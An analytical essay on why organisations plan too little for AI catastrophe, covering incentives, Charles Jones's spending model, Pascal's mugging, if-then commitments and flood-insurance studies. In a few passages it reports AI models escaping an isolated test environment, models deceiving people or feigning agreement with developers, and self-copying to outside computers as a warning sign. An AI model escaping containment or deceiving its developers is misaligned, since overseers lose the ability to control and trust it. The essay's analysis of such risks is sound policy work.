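If incentives have already led a company to do little contingency planning, a low probability estimate is a convenient way to explain that choice. "The risk is remote" sounds better than "other people would pay for most of the damage". The company can get a low estimate without lying, by commissioning a forecast that stops at 2030, counting only disasters above a very high death toll, or not asking for second opinions once the first is reassuring. NASA's managers had a launch schedule to keep, and they estimated the shuttle's risk to be far lower than their engineers did.

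The wish to avoid planning would then have produced both the low estimates and the thin plans, so the two would go together without the estimates causing the thin plans. Persuading such a company that its number was wrong would achieve little, because it would find another objection, perhaps that planning was premature or that a plan would alarm customers. If the law required planning, the company would have less reason to keep its estimate low, and the estimate might rise without any new evidence about AI.

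The same pattern could arise without any motive to deceive. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups. People who think AI is safe are more willing to found an AI company, and people who are confident of avoiding accidents see less need to plan for them.

It is easy to allege that self-interest lowered an estimate but hard to prove it, and many low estimates are sincere. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, for instance, had no product to defend. A company's low estimate deserves more suspicion when it is much lower than the estimates of people with nothing at stake, or when it falls as the cost of acting on it rises.

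### Separating incentives from neglect

If incentives are the cause, plans should be thin even where risk estimates are high, and changing who pays should affect planning more than changing people's estimates does. Estimates should matter more if neglect is the cause.

Liability matters more than estimates mainly where a higher estimate wouldn't lead to planning, as with an official who gets no credit for it at any probability. For a developer, the formula treats the probability and its share of the loss alike, so a developer with a 1% estimate and a 5% share would start planning if either more than quadrupled. A larger legal bill doesn't affect a developer that lacks the assets to pay the present one. Such a developer would need compulsory insurance, with premiums that fell if it prepared.

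Both causes can operate at once, and when they do, tests that change only one of them are misleading. The table shows whether three imaginary developers would buy the $10 million plan. One counts only its own losses. Another counts everyone's losses but treats any annual risk below 1% as zero. The third has both faults.

| Estimated annual risk | Share of loss borne | Counts only its own losses | Ignores risks below 1% | Both |
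|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 5% | No | No | No |
| 1.1% | 5% | No | Yes | No |
| 0.9% | 100% | Yes | No | No |
| 1.1% | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Making the last developer fully liable and raising its estimate to 1.1% would together produce a new plan, but neither change would do so alone. A government that changed only the liability might therefore conclude that incentives don't matter, and a campaign that changed only the estimate might suggest that estimates don't matter.

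Incentives can also cause neglect. In the earlier search-cost example, a study that settles whether the annual risk is 1% is worth up to $2 million a year to a ministry. The same study is worth nothing to a developer that bears 5% of the loss, because the developer would not buy the plan even if the risk were 1%. It has no reason to find out the risk, so its board may never see an estimate. Neglect also weakens incentives, since the threat of a lawsuit won't move managers who think the accident is impossible.

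Most of the evidence that changing who pays can change conduct comes from other industries. Trout cites research on environmental damage showing that firms that could not have paid for an accident took less care, and that compulsory insurance improved outcomes. This favours the incentive explanation, but not decisively, because insurance replaces a small chance of an enormous bill with a certain annual premium, which even a manager who ignores a 0.5% risk will notice.

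## How much planning a small probability justifies

Little or no planning for an AI catastrophe may be the right response to a small risk, though neglect and bad incentives could each lead people to prepare too little. People who agree that planning should be in proportion to the stakes still disagree widely about how much planning that means. One economist's model justifies spending 8% of national income on a risk of one in 200. Several AI researchers think this kind of reasoning could justify preparing for almost any frightening story. Other writers would plan without relying on a probability.

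### What it is worth to reduce a 1% risk of extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that rate, a person would give up $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. If the risk falls within the next two decades, removing it would be worth about 5% of GDP a year.

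Money might remove only part of the danger, and Jones's model allows for this. In the model, the danger comes once, at the end of *T* years. Until then, people spend a fraction *s* of GDP each year on reducing it and consume the rest. The risk that remains is

δ(*s*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*s*).

δ₀ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk which money could ever remove, and α measures how fast spending removes it. Since α is hard to picture, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent one whole year's GDP on the problem. If that fraction is ξ, then α = −*T* ln(1 − ξ).

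In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% at the end of ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which makes α about 6.9. Jones therefore does not assume that safety is cheap.

What makes the spending worthwhile is the value of life. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones reduces this to about 120, mostly because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left to lose when the danger arrives. With *v* standing for that number, people should keep spending until a little more safety is worth no more than the consumption they give up for it:

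αφδ₀*v*e^(−α*s*) = 1 / (1 − *s*)².

The left side is the value of the lives that slightly more spending would save on average. It falls as spending rises because less removable risk remains. The right side is the value of the lost consumption, which grows as people have less to live on.

| Risk of extinction over the decade | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
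| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 0.33% | about 4% |
| 0.24% or less | nothing |

The first three results come from Jones's March 2025 draft, and the other two follow from the equation. Ten years of spending would reduce a 1% risk to 0.67%. The abstract of Jones's later published chapter keeps the general conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

The equation also shows when to spend nothing. If nobody has spent anything yet, *s* is zero and the right side equals 1. When the left side is already below 1, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. This happens when

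δ₀ < 1 / (αφ*v*) = 1 / (6.9 × 0.5 × 120) ≈ 0.24%.

Jones's simpler condition replaces α with ξ*T*, which is 5 at baseline, and puts the cut-off at 0.33%. The approximation is rough, since the full equation still gives spending of about 4% of GDP at that level of risk.

The best amount of spending shrinks gradually to zero as the risk falls to 0.24%, and doubling the value placed on life would halve that cut-off, so it is not a fixed level below which the risk stops being a concern.

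Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks between zero and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending of $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told Dave Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school.

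Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work for the AI developer Anthropic, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of a later article. Anthropic approached him after he had finished that article, well after the 2025 model.

### Objections to the model

The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, admired Jones's paper but thought it unclear what the money would buy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they hoped to avoid. With spending on AI safety, both the sacrifice and the benefit are vaguer. Many of the proposed measures would also slow AI development, so their cost is hard to separate from the benefits society would forgo. When Lashkari wrote, investment in AI was only about 1% of US GDP,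 a small fraction of the 15.8% in Jones's baseline.

The objection is strong because the results depend heavily on ξ, which Jones picked rather than measured. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk is zero. Jones's figures therefore support the general claim that a 1% risk could justify a great deal of spending more strongly than they support 15.8% as the right amount.

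Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should spend much more on AI safety, but doubts that the $10 million figure shows what people would pay to avoid extinction. She looked at US spending on asteroid defense. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, the spending is worthwhile if each life is worth about $750,000, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model.

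Putting Chevalier's figure into the model raises the cut-off tenfold, to about 2.4%, and the best spending on a 1% risk falls from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. But this justifies spending nothing only if the asteroid budget is about right. Chevalier suggests that the public may find small probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the expense to one another. If so, the asteroid budget could be too small for the same reasons that plans for AI might be.

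The model also concerns prevention, and a contingency plan might cost far less. At $7.5 million a life, the deaths of all Americans would be a loss of roughly $2.6 quadrillion. The hypothetical plan from earlier sections costs $10 million a year, or $100 million over the decade. If it had a one-in-10,000 chance of stopping a catastrophe already under way, it would save an average of $260 billion per catastrophe, and would break even at a risk of about 0.04% over the decade. That is a sixth of the risk below which Jones's model justifies no spending, so someone who put the risk at 0.1% could reject Jones's programme and still have good reason to write the plan.

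But nobody can check the one-in-10,000 figure. When the loss is $2.6 quadrillion, a planner can make almost any plan look well worth its cost by assuming, without evidence, that it has a small chance of success.

### The case for planning very little

Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's telling, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until even a minuscule chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet on average. Anyone who decides only by multiplying probabilities by stakes can be exploited in this way by someone who claims the stakes are high enough.

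*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 piece by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three Montreal academics and a Google vice president), compares the case for making extinction from AI a global priority to Pascal's wager. The wager holds that an eternity in hell is so bad that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence is. If a loss is infinite, it outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, so there is no point in discussing the probability.

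That is a good reason to reject infinite losses, but Jones uses finite ones. He counts the lives of people already alive, at the price regulators use for car safety. Carl Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They argue that democratic governments should not base policy on the vast number of people who might live in the future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

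Finite stakes limit what a mugger can demand. With a loss of $2.6 quadrillion, even a plan certain to work would not be worth $100 million if the chance of extinction over the decade were below about 1 in 25 million. A 1% risk is about 250,000 times higher than that, and people routinely insure and plan against risks of that size. The worry about mugging applies better to the invented plan's one-in-10,000 chance of success, which a planner could raise or lower at will.

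Opportunity cost is a more practical objection. A plan may be worth more than it costs and still be a poor use of the money. If a health ministry could save a life for every $50,000 it spent, $10 million a year would save 200 lives a year, worth $2 billion at $10 million each. At a 0.4% annual risk of the $100 billion AI failure, the contingency plan saves an average of $20 million a year. That is twice its cost, but only a hundredth of the value the health programme would produce with the same money. The two would be equally good only if the risk were 40% a year.

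If the ministry has a fixed budget and would actually spend the money on health, it should drop the plan, and nobody could fairly accuse it of neglecting a small risk. But governments are seldom in that position. A ministry that can save lives for $50,000 should expand the programme whatever it decides about AI, and the same comparison would rule out many safety rules that rich countries accept. The objection is much stronger against spending 15.8% of GDP, which would require cuts to nearly everything else, than against a $10 million plan.

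Richards and colleagues are at least as concerned about limited attention, since legislatures can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many dangers. They think a focus on extinction would draw effort away from addressing harms that AI already causes, such as surveillance, manipulation and biased decisions. They also fear that rules written for a hypothetical superintelligence would fit present problems badly. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might make the industry less transparent and help monopolies.

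This is mostly an argument about regulation and public priorities. A contingency plan needs a few officials to write it and some senior people to rehearse it, which takes real effort but not much of a legislature's time. Richards and colleagues want some research on unlikely extinction events to continue, but they oppose ranking extinction from AI alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

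They give asteroids as an example of a known danger that gets little money because it is improbable. The United States does prepare for asteroids, however. Chevalier notes that it has a planetary defence office, spends about $300 million a year on the problem and in 2022 changed the course of a harmless asteroid as a test. It does this even though the chance of an impact that might bring down civilisation is only about 1 in 700,000 a year. The LEAP experts' figure for an AI catastrophe under slow progress is more than a hundred times higher.

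Richards and colleagues' best reason for waiting is that they expect to see the danger coming. They argue that an AI system would need people until machines ran mines, power stations, chip factories and the shipping between them. Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. If they are right, spending heavily now would be premature.

A checkpoint is useful only if someone is watching for it and knows what to do when it is reached, which requires contingency planning. The warning signs may also differ from the expected ones, such as automated mines or chip factories. According to CNAS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment.

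### When the argument for a low estimate may be wrong

Some people reach a very low estimate by reasoning that many unlikely things would all have to happen before AI could kill everyone. If five steps each have a one-in-five chance, the chance of all five is about 0.03%. Such arguments can be sound, but the person making one should allow for the possibility that they have made a mistake.

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable*, about claims that particle accelerators could not destroy the world. When a scientist calculates a tiny probability of disaster, that figure is the probability if the argument is correct. The overall probability is

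P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%. Its author thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 2% if it were. The total is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.11%,

which is eleven times the original estimate. More than nine-tenths of the total comes from the possibility of error. Refining the argument until it gave 0.0001% would therefore hardly matter, because the total would still be about 0.1%. It would help more to have critics look for mistakes.

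The correction can change a decision. If these are annual risks of the $100 billion failure, a plan that cost $3 million a year and saved $5 billion when the failure happened would break even at 0.06%. It would look like a waste of money at 0.01% and worth buying at 0.11%. The $10 million plan, which breaks even at 0.2%, would still not be worth buying.

High estimates need the same correction. If someone's argument gives a 50% risk, but they think there is a 30% chance the argument is flawed and would put the risk at 1% without it, their overall estimate should be about 35%. Allowing for mistakes tends to raise a very low estimate, though, because it has almost no room to fall.

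Sceptics can reasonably ask where the 2% comes from. It is the estimate someone would hold without the argument, and people disagree about that too. If it were 0.02%, the total would barely move from 0.01%. The correction also does not protect against the mugger, who can always point out that Pascal's reasons for distrust might be mistaken. It works best when independent evidence supports the second number, such as a survey of people who have considered the argument and still see a substantial risk. Such surveys exist for AI, so a confident estimate of 0.01% is hard to defend, although a vague low estimate is easier.

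### Planning without an agreed number

Perhaps planners should not use these probabilities at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts of AI extinction make speculation look like measurement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Nor is there a well-tested theory for calculating the risk, as there is for an asteroid's path. The forecasts therefore rest on people's judgement, and stating that judgement as a precise number does not make it more reliable.

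Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the best-known critics of AI doom forecasts, favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends resilience, which means building society's ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. Contingency planning fits that description well, so they have a reason to support it that does not depend on any forecast.

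Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism about the numbers also counts against dismissing the risk. Estimates of 10% and 0.01% may both be worthless, and an official who says that the probability is unknowable cannot then treat it as zero. They would presumably agree, though they oppose costly restrictions on AI. But the same uncertainty means that nobody can be confident those restrictions are unnecessary.

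Emergency planners often work from a plausible scenario instead of a probability. Wasil and colleagues apply this method to AI. They choose a threat, describe one way it might unfold, work out how the government would detect it and respond, and then look for gaps. They don't argue for an exact likelihood, because they think it is enough that many leading researchers consider their assumptions plausible.

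In one of the researchers' scenarios, a developer lets a new model automate much of its research because it fears that a less careful competitor will do so first. Some employees are alarmed by the model's test results but don't know which official to contact. The researchers recommend a government hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies. The lack of a known contact is a real gap whether the scenario has a 0.1% or a 10% chance of happening, and a hotline is cheap enough that it may be worth setting up in either case.

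CNAS recommends that the US government hold regular exercises with companies and prepare plans for AI risk scenarios so that it can change policy quickly. CNAS wants to avoid heavy regulation based on speculation, but it also doesn't want the government to wait for proof, because effective measures take time to develop.

### Promises that depend on a warning sign

An if-then commitment lets people postpone part of the argument about probabilities. A developer or government promises that if an AI model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, certain protective measures will be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents such commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without needlessly slowing the technology. In a companion paper, Holden Karnofsky (2024) adds that the promise may include delaying a model's deployment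 if necessary.

Sceptics and worriers can both have reason to sign. Suppose the warning sign is a test showing that a model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there. A sceptic puts the chance of seeing this in a given year at 2%, and a worrier puts it at 60%. They agree that the $100 billion failure would have a 5% chance of happening that year if the test showed this, and a negligible chance otherwise. The sceptic's overall estimate is therefore 0.1%, and the worrier's is 3%.

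At those estimates, only the worrier would pay $10 million every year for the plan, since it breaks even at a risk of 0.2% a year. If they could instead pay only in years when the sign appears, the sceptic would expect to pay 2% of $10 million, or $200,000 a year, for a plan that saves $5 million a year on average. The worrier would expect to pay $6 million a year and save $150 million. Both should accept this arrangement, even though the worrier's estimate of the risk is thirty times the sceptic's.

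People who disagree about how likely a warning sign is can still agree on a plan for it if they agree about what it would mean. In many disputes about AI, they disagree about the meaning too. One expert may think that a model able to explain how to make a biological weapon is an emergency, while another thinks that the explanation is the easy part and most people would fail at the laboratory work. These experts would need a different sign, perhaps a trial in which novices complete the difficult steps with the model's help.

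Timing is another difficulty, because the example assumes that the plan can be ready as soon as the sign appears. If training the response team takes two years and the danger arrives two months after the sign, the promise is worthless. Signatories would have to do the slow work in advance and leave only the fast or expensive measures until the sign appears. The sceptic would then bear some of the cost that the arrangement was meant to avoid. But the slow work may be cheap. For example, deciding who can order a shutdown costs far less than carrying one out.

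Delaying a valuable model would be much more expensive than a $10 million plan. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, the economist Justin Wolfers (2026) thinks that Americans should accept a greater chance of losing their bet on AI in return for guardrails. He points out that the investment at stake amounts to only a year or two of economic growth. A sceptic who signs a promise to delay expects never to have to keep it, but may worry that a vague warning sign will force a needless delay.

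People may also see a warning sign and carry on as before. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes commitments that someone might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model appeared to deceive people or feign agreement with its developers' aims. According to the essay, models have since done this or come close, and companies have not paused. Nobody had actually made that commitment, and choosing signs afterwards makes it easy to find some that have appeared. Still, the example suggests that a sign that sounds alarming in advance can seem ordinary by the time it appears. Writing down a commitment beforehand, with a precise test, is meant to prevent this, although developers may not keep it.

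### Choosing between scenarios

The main objection to planning without probabilities is that it leaves no way to rank scenarios. Wasil and colleagues describe three dangers: loss of control, the theft of a powerful model and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. A government that can rehearse only one of them needs a reason to choose it. Severity alone is a poor guide, as the American scoring of terrorist targets showed. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. The obvious reason is that an invasion seems extremely unlikely, which is a judgement of probability even without a number.

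Calling an assumption "plausible" is also a judgement about probability. Wasil and colleagues use the number of leading researchers who accept an assumption as a rough guide to how likely it is. This seems reasonable, and far better than treating every imaginable disaster alike, but it still relies on a loose judgement of probability.

Planners can often use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate. Lashkari mentions a rule from economics for people who don't trust any single probability, which is to choose the action that does best under the worst probability they consider credible. Suppose credible estimates of the $100 billion failure run from 0.01% to 0.3% a year. At 0.3%, the expected loss is $300 million without the $10 million plan and $295 million with it, including the plan's cost, so the rule favours buying the plan. However, the highest estimate always determines the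 choice, so anyone trying to extract money from planners has a strong incentive to supply a high one.

Another rule, minimax regret, favors the option whose worst possible mistake is less costly. Buying the plan wastes an average of $9.5 million a year if the true risk is 0.01%, while going without it loses an average of $5 million a year if the true risk is 0.3%. The rule therefore favors not buying. If credible estimates go as high as 1%, however, going without the plan could lose $40 million a year, and the rule favors buying. A ministry could therefore decide without settling whether the risk is 0.01% or 1%, but it would have to decide whether to take the 1% estimate seriously.

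## Flood insurance and whether people ignore small risks

Many American homeowners face a 1% risk of flooding each year, and most of them seem not to take it seriously. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimated that only 17% of the residents worst hit by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance, and the federal government later paid more than $1.2 billion in housing assistance. *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks* (Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, 2015) reports that 20% of households in the area of New York City flooded by Hurricane Sandy had flood insurance when it struck in 2012.

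Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so owners need a separate policy, usually from a federal programme. The programme had about 2 million policies in 1980 and 5.5 million in 2007. Growth then stalled, and by 2018 the number was falling.

If people treat small probabilities as zero, few will buy flood insurance, but low coverage could have other explanations, such as price. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) points out that the programme charges most owners 30–40% more than their expected claims, so anyone who cares only about the average result should refuse to buy. The homeowner in the earlier example, who had an expected loss of $2,000 a year and would pay up to $3,000 to avoid it, should still buy at $2,800, but a slightly less cautious neighbour should not. Price can't fully explain low coverage, though, because few people bought policies in the early 1970s, when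 the government subsidised them heavily.

Owners might also forgo insurance because they expect government aid. Interviewers tested this in the 1970s by questioning 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California, about half of them insured. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, were surprised by how many of the uninsured expected no federal aid. Most interviewees seemed never to have thought about how they would recover from a disaster. That looks more like neglect of the risk than reliance on aid (charity hazard), although later data on disaster grants show that free aid does reduce insurance coverage.

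Robert Meyer, who studies insurance and consumer behaviour at Wharton, thinks people also copy their neighbours. If nobody on the street has flood insurance, going without it seems fine.

### The line on the flood map

The law requires flood insurance only for homes with a federally backed mortgage inside the "100-year" zone on FEMA's maps, where the official chance of a flood is at least 1% a year. Enforcement is inconsistent, and often fewer than half of homes are insured, even in high-risk zones. Gallagher calculates that 97% of policyholders buy by choice.

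Lower insurance coverage just outside a flood zone doesn't by itself show that people neglect small risks, even though floodwater can cross that boundary. The requirement to buy insurance ends there, the official probability of a flood drops to 0.2% a year in the neighbouring "500-year" zone, and the price of insurance changes. Any of these could reduce coverage.

Owners' estimates of their flood risk are probably not among them. The zone a home is in hardly seems to affect how likely its owner thinks a flood is. In New York, 46% of the owners surveyed inside the 100-year zone thought their homes would flood more than once a century, compared with 44% in the 500-year zone and 49% in the zone that FEMA considers safer still.

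Owners who believed the map could still be wrong about their risk. Storm simulations by Botzen and colleagues put the average risk to the surveyed homes in the 500-year zone at about 1.6% a year, eight times the official 0.2%. An owner who trusted FEMA and ignored any risk below 1% would, by that estimate, be ignoring a risk above 1%.

### After a flood

Gallagher compared 18 years of federal flood insurance records with 643 large floods, which together hit 92% of the counties studied. Which communities flood in a given year is mostly chance, so those that didn't flood show roughly what would have happened in the others without a flood. After a flood, the number of policies per person rose by as much as 9%, then declined until the effect was gone after nine years. In later estimates for places where insurance is voluntary, the rise was 7% and disappeared after five years.

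Nothing about the insurance had changed. The government sets premiums nationally and doesn't raise them for a house that has flooded. Most communities also had decades of flood records, so one more flood added little information about the odds. The extra purchases suggest that people protect themselves more when a disaster feels more likely, even if they have learned almost nothing new.

Regret may matter as much in decisions to buy insurance as any change in people's estimates of the risk. In the hurricane experiment described in *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, participants knew the odds would stay the same from one period to the next, but many of the uninsured still bought cover after a loss, when they were unhappy about having gone without it.

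Flood insurance purchases also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded community and lasted six years. It did not depend on whether the two places had similar histories of flooding, which should have mattered to anyone using news of the flood to judge their own risk.

The later decline could happen without anyone forgetting, because families who remember the flood move away and newcomers replace them. Gallagher found that coverage returned to its old level faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, as one would expect if newcomers were part of the reason.

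This supports the idea that low estimates reduce preparation, but the effect is modest. A town with 1,000 policies would have about 1,090 at the peak, so most uninsured people stay uninsured even soon after a flood. Some may think that another flood is unlikely so soon after the last. Still, if a low estimate were the main thing stopping people from buying insurance, a flood should have led more of them to buy it.

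### Experiments with rare losses

Outside the laboratory, rare losses differ from common ones in many ways besides probability. In the experiments reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, Paul Slovic and colleagues varied only the probability and size of the loss. Subjects imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns and losing points if it was blue. In one urn, 1 ball in 1,000 was blue, and drawing it meant losing 1,000 points. In another, 250 in 1,000 were blue, and drawing one meant losing 4 points. The expected loss and the insurance premium were each one point for every urn.

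Subjects preferred to insure against the ball that was drawn often and caused a small loss, although someone who dislikes risk should most want to insure against the rare, ruinous one. Players showed the same preference in a five-hour computer game in which they ran a farm, chose crops, fertiliser and insurance, and earned a salary that depended on how the farm did. Kunreuther and Slovic add that people seemed to see insurance as an investment, so a policy that never paid out felt like wasted money. That view could explain the preference even if nobody treated a small probability as zero.

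The urn result has not held up well. In *To Insure or not to Insure*, Theil (2000) gave 118 students in Vienna the same odds but described them as losses per thousand and used money instead of points. The premium again equalled the expected loss.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the 1977 urns (points) | Loss in Theil's version (money) | Theil's students who preferred insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
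| 0.5% | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 5% | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

These students preferred to insure against the unlikely large losses. Theil also compared 491 people across his own and two other sets of experiments, and concluded that the urns and points had produced the original result. Loubergé and Outreville suspected that the result came from how the questions were grouped. When they asked about each risk separately and in mixed order, people insured against the rare losses. When they listed the risks together, as in 1977, between 40% and 60% of people insured against each one.

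A later American experiment, unlike the urns and Theil's questionnaire, put the subjects' own money at stake. Participants first earned $60 by answering at least eight of 15 general-knowledge questions correctly. They then decided whether to insure against each of 18 possible losses, knowing that one decision, chosen at random, would count. They bought more insurance against the less likely losses when the expected loss and the insurer's mark-up were held constant.

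This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the view that people ignore small risks. When people know the odds and have to think about them, a small probability does not by itself stop them from buying insurance. If homeowners under-insure against floods, something else about floods must be at least partly responsible, such as the difficulty of finding out the odds.

But a larger experiment, reported in *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019), suggests the opposite. In it, 1,730 students and online workers earned money in a task and then chose how much of a possible loss to insure. The size of the loss stayed the same, while its probability and the insurer's mark-up varied. The researchers used each person's choices between lotteries to fit 17 standard models of decision-making, including expected utility and prospect theory. Every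 model predicted that people would insure at least as large a share of the loss when it was unlikely, since insurance would then be cheap, but people insured a smaller share.

In the first experiment, rare losses were larger than common ones, which may have caught people's attention. In the second, they were no larger, and participants may simply have bought cover for losses that seemed likely. Jaspersen and colleagues also found that people gave price far less attention than the models predicted, so a low premium did little to make up for a low probability. An AI catastrophe resembles the rare losses in the first experiment because it would be far larger than the everyday failures that draw on the same budget.

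### Nothing or far too much

An average can hide the fact that some people ignore a small risk. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked people to bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At that probability, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than 4 cents. McClelland and colleagues report that the same split appeared when they raised the loss to $40, and that it lasted through 50 rounds.

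Suppose six people in ten bid nothing for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $40, and the other four bid $1 each. The average bid is 40 cents, which equals the expected loss, but six people have no protection, and the others' excessive caution doesn't help them. A country has only one government, so if officials differ as much as these bidders, its preparations may depend heavily on who is in charge.

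Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found a similar split when the stakes were large and the probabilities very small. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people paid nothing and the rest paid more. What people would pay depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was, and multiplying a vague probability by 1,000 barely changed it.

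This result counts against the claim that low estimates cause people to prepare too little. If a thousandfold difference in probability hardly matters, persuading an official to raise an estimate of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% may achieve little unless the official also starts to worry. The result also suggests that people might neglect AI risk less than better-measured risks, because estimates of AI catastrophe are so vague.

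People may both neglect and overreact to small risks, but at different probabilities. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) argue that people give low probabilities too much weight but ignore extremely low ones. The usual formulas for prospect theory include only the first tendency, so they imply that people would fully insure against any loss that was unlikely enough, even at a bad price, which people don't do.

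The line between "low" and "extremely low" risk is unclear. Most of Theil's students wanted insurance against a 0.1% risk, while some of McClelland's bidders offered nothing against a 1% risk. If people have a threshold of concern, it seems to vary a good deal from person to person, and perhaps with how the question is asked.

### What New Yorkers got wrong

About six months after Sandy, interviewers telephoned more than 1,000 homeowners on New York City's flood plains. Botzen and colleagues compared the owners' estimates with a model based on 549 simulated storms. In the table, "about right" means within 50% of the model's figure.

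| Owner's estimate | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| Damage if a flood happens | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Expected damage (probability × damage) | 35% | 18% | 48% |

Half the owners estimated a higher flood probability than the model's. A campaign to raise their probability estimates would have addressed the wrong mistake, since they were more likely to underestimate the damage. In the break-even formula, halving *L* has the same effect as halving *p*, so someone whose probability estimate is accurate or even too high can still prepare too little. Someone who expects an AI failure to mean a day of lost service may also prepare too little. But the last row shows that the two errors did not cancel out, since more owners overestimated their expected damage than underestimated it.

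The view that people ignore small risks better fits a minority of owners, the roughly 28% who said the chance of a flood was too low to concern them. They gave lower estimates of both the probability and the damage than other owners did, but their homes were no safer according to the model. Owners who completely trusted the city's flood management also expected less damage.

About 70% of the owners had just suffered damage from Sandy when they were surveyed, and presumably fewer would have worried about floods a few years earlier. Their exaggerated estimates in 2013 cannot explain why so many households were uninsured in 2012, and low estimates may have been the reason then.

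### Describing the risk over many years

Restating a 1% annual flood risk over 30 years, the length of a typical American mortgage, turns it into 26%.

Psychologists first tried describing a risk over a longer period with seat belts. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, note that only about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, so a driver could reasonably feel safe without a belt on any one trip. Over 50 years of driving, the chance of dying in an accident was about 1% and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%. People who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favorably, and later research suggested that broadcasting such messages could get more people to wear them.

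The fullest test with insurance is a series of six online experiments with almost 10,000 participants. In the first, participants started each of 15 rounds with $95 and either paid 45 cents for safety or took a 1% chance of losing $45. About one person in 100 would receive real money based on their choices. Half the participants were told the chance of a loss was 1% per round, and the other half that the chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds was 26%. In the first round, people who saw the 26% figure were 11.7 percentage points more likely to pay. When the experimenters presented the choice as flood insurance, the difference grew to 15.2 points.

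This is the best evidence that some people neglect small probabilities, because only the description of the risk changed. But most people did not neglect the risk, since about 62% of those who saw only the 1% figure bought the flood insurance at a price equal to the expected loss. Describing the risk over a longer period persuaded roughly two-fifths of the rest to buy it.

The effect of describing the risk over a longer period did not wear off over the 15 rounds. It was just as large when insurance cost almost three times the expected loss, a price that only a very cautious person should accept. That is less encouraging, because it suggests people can be led to buy bad protection as well as good.

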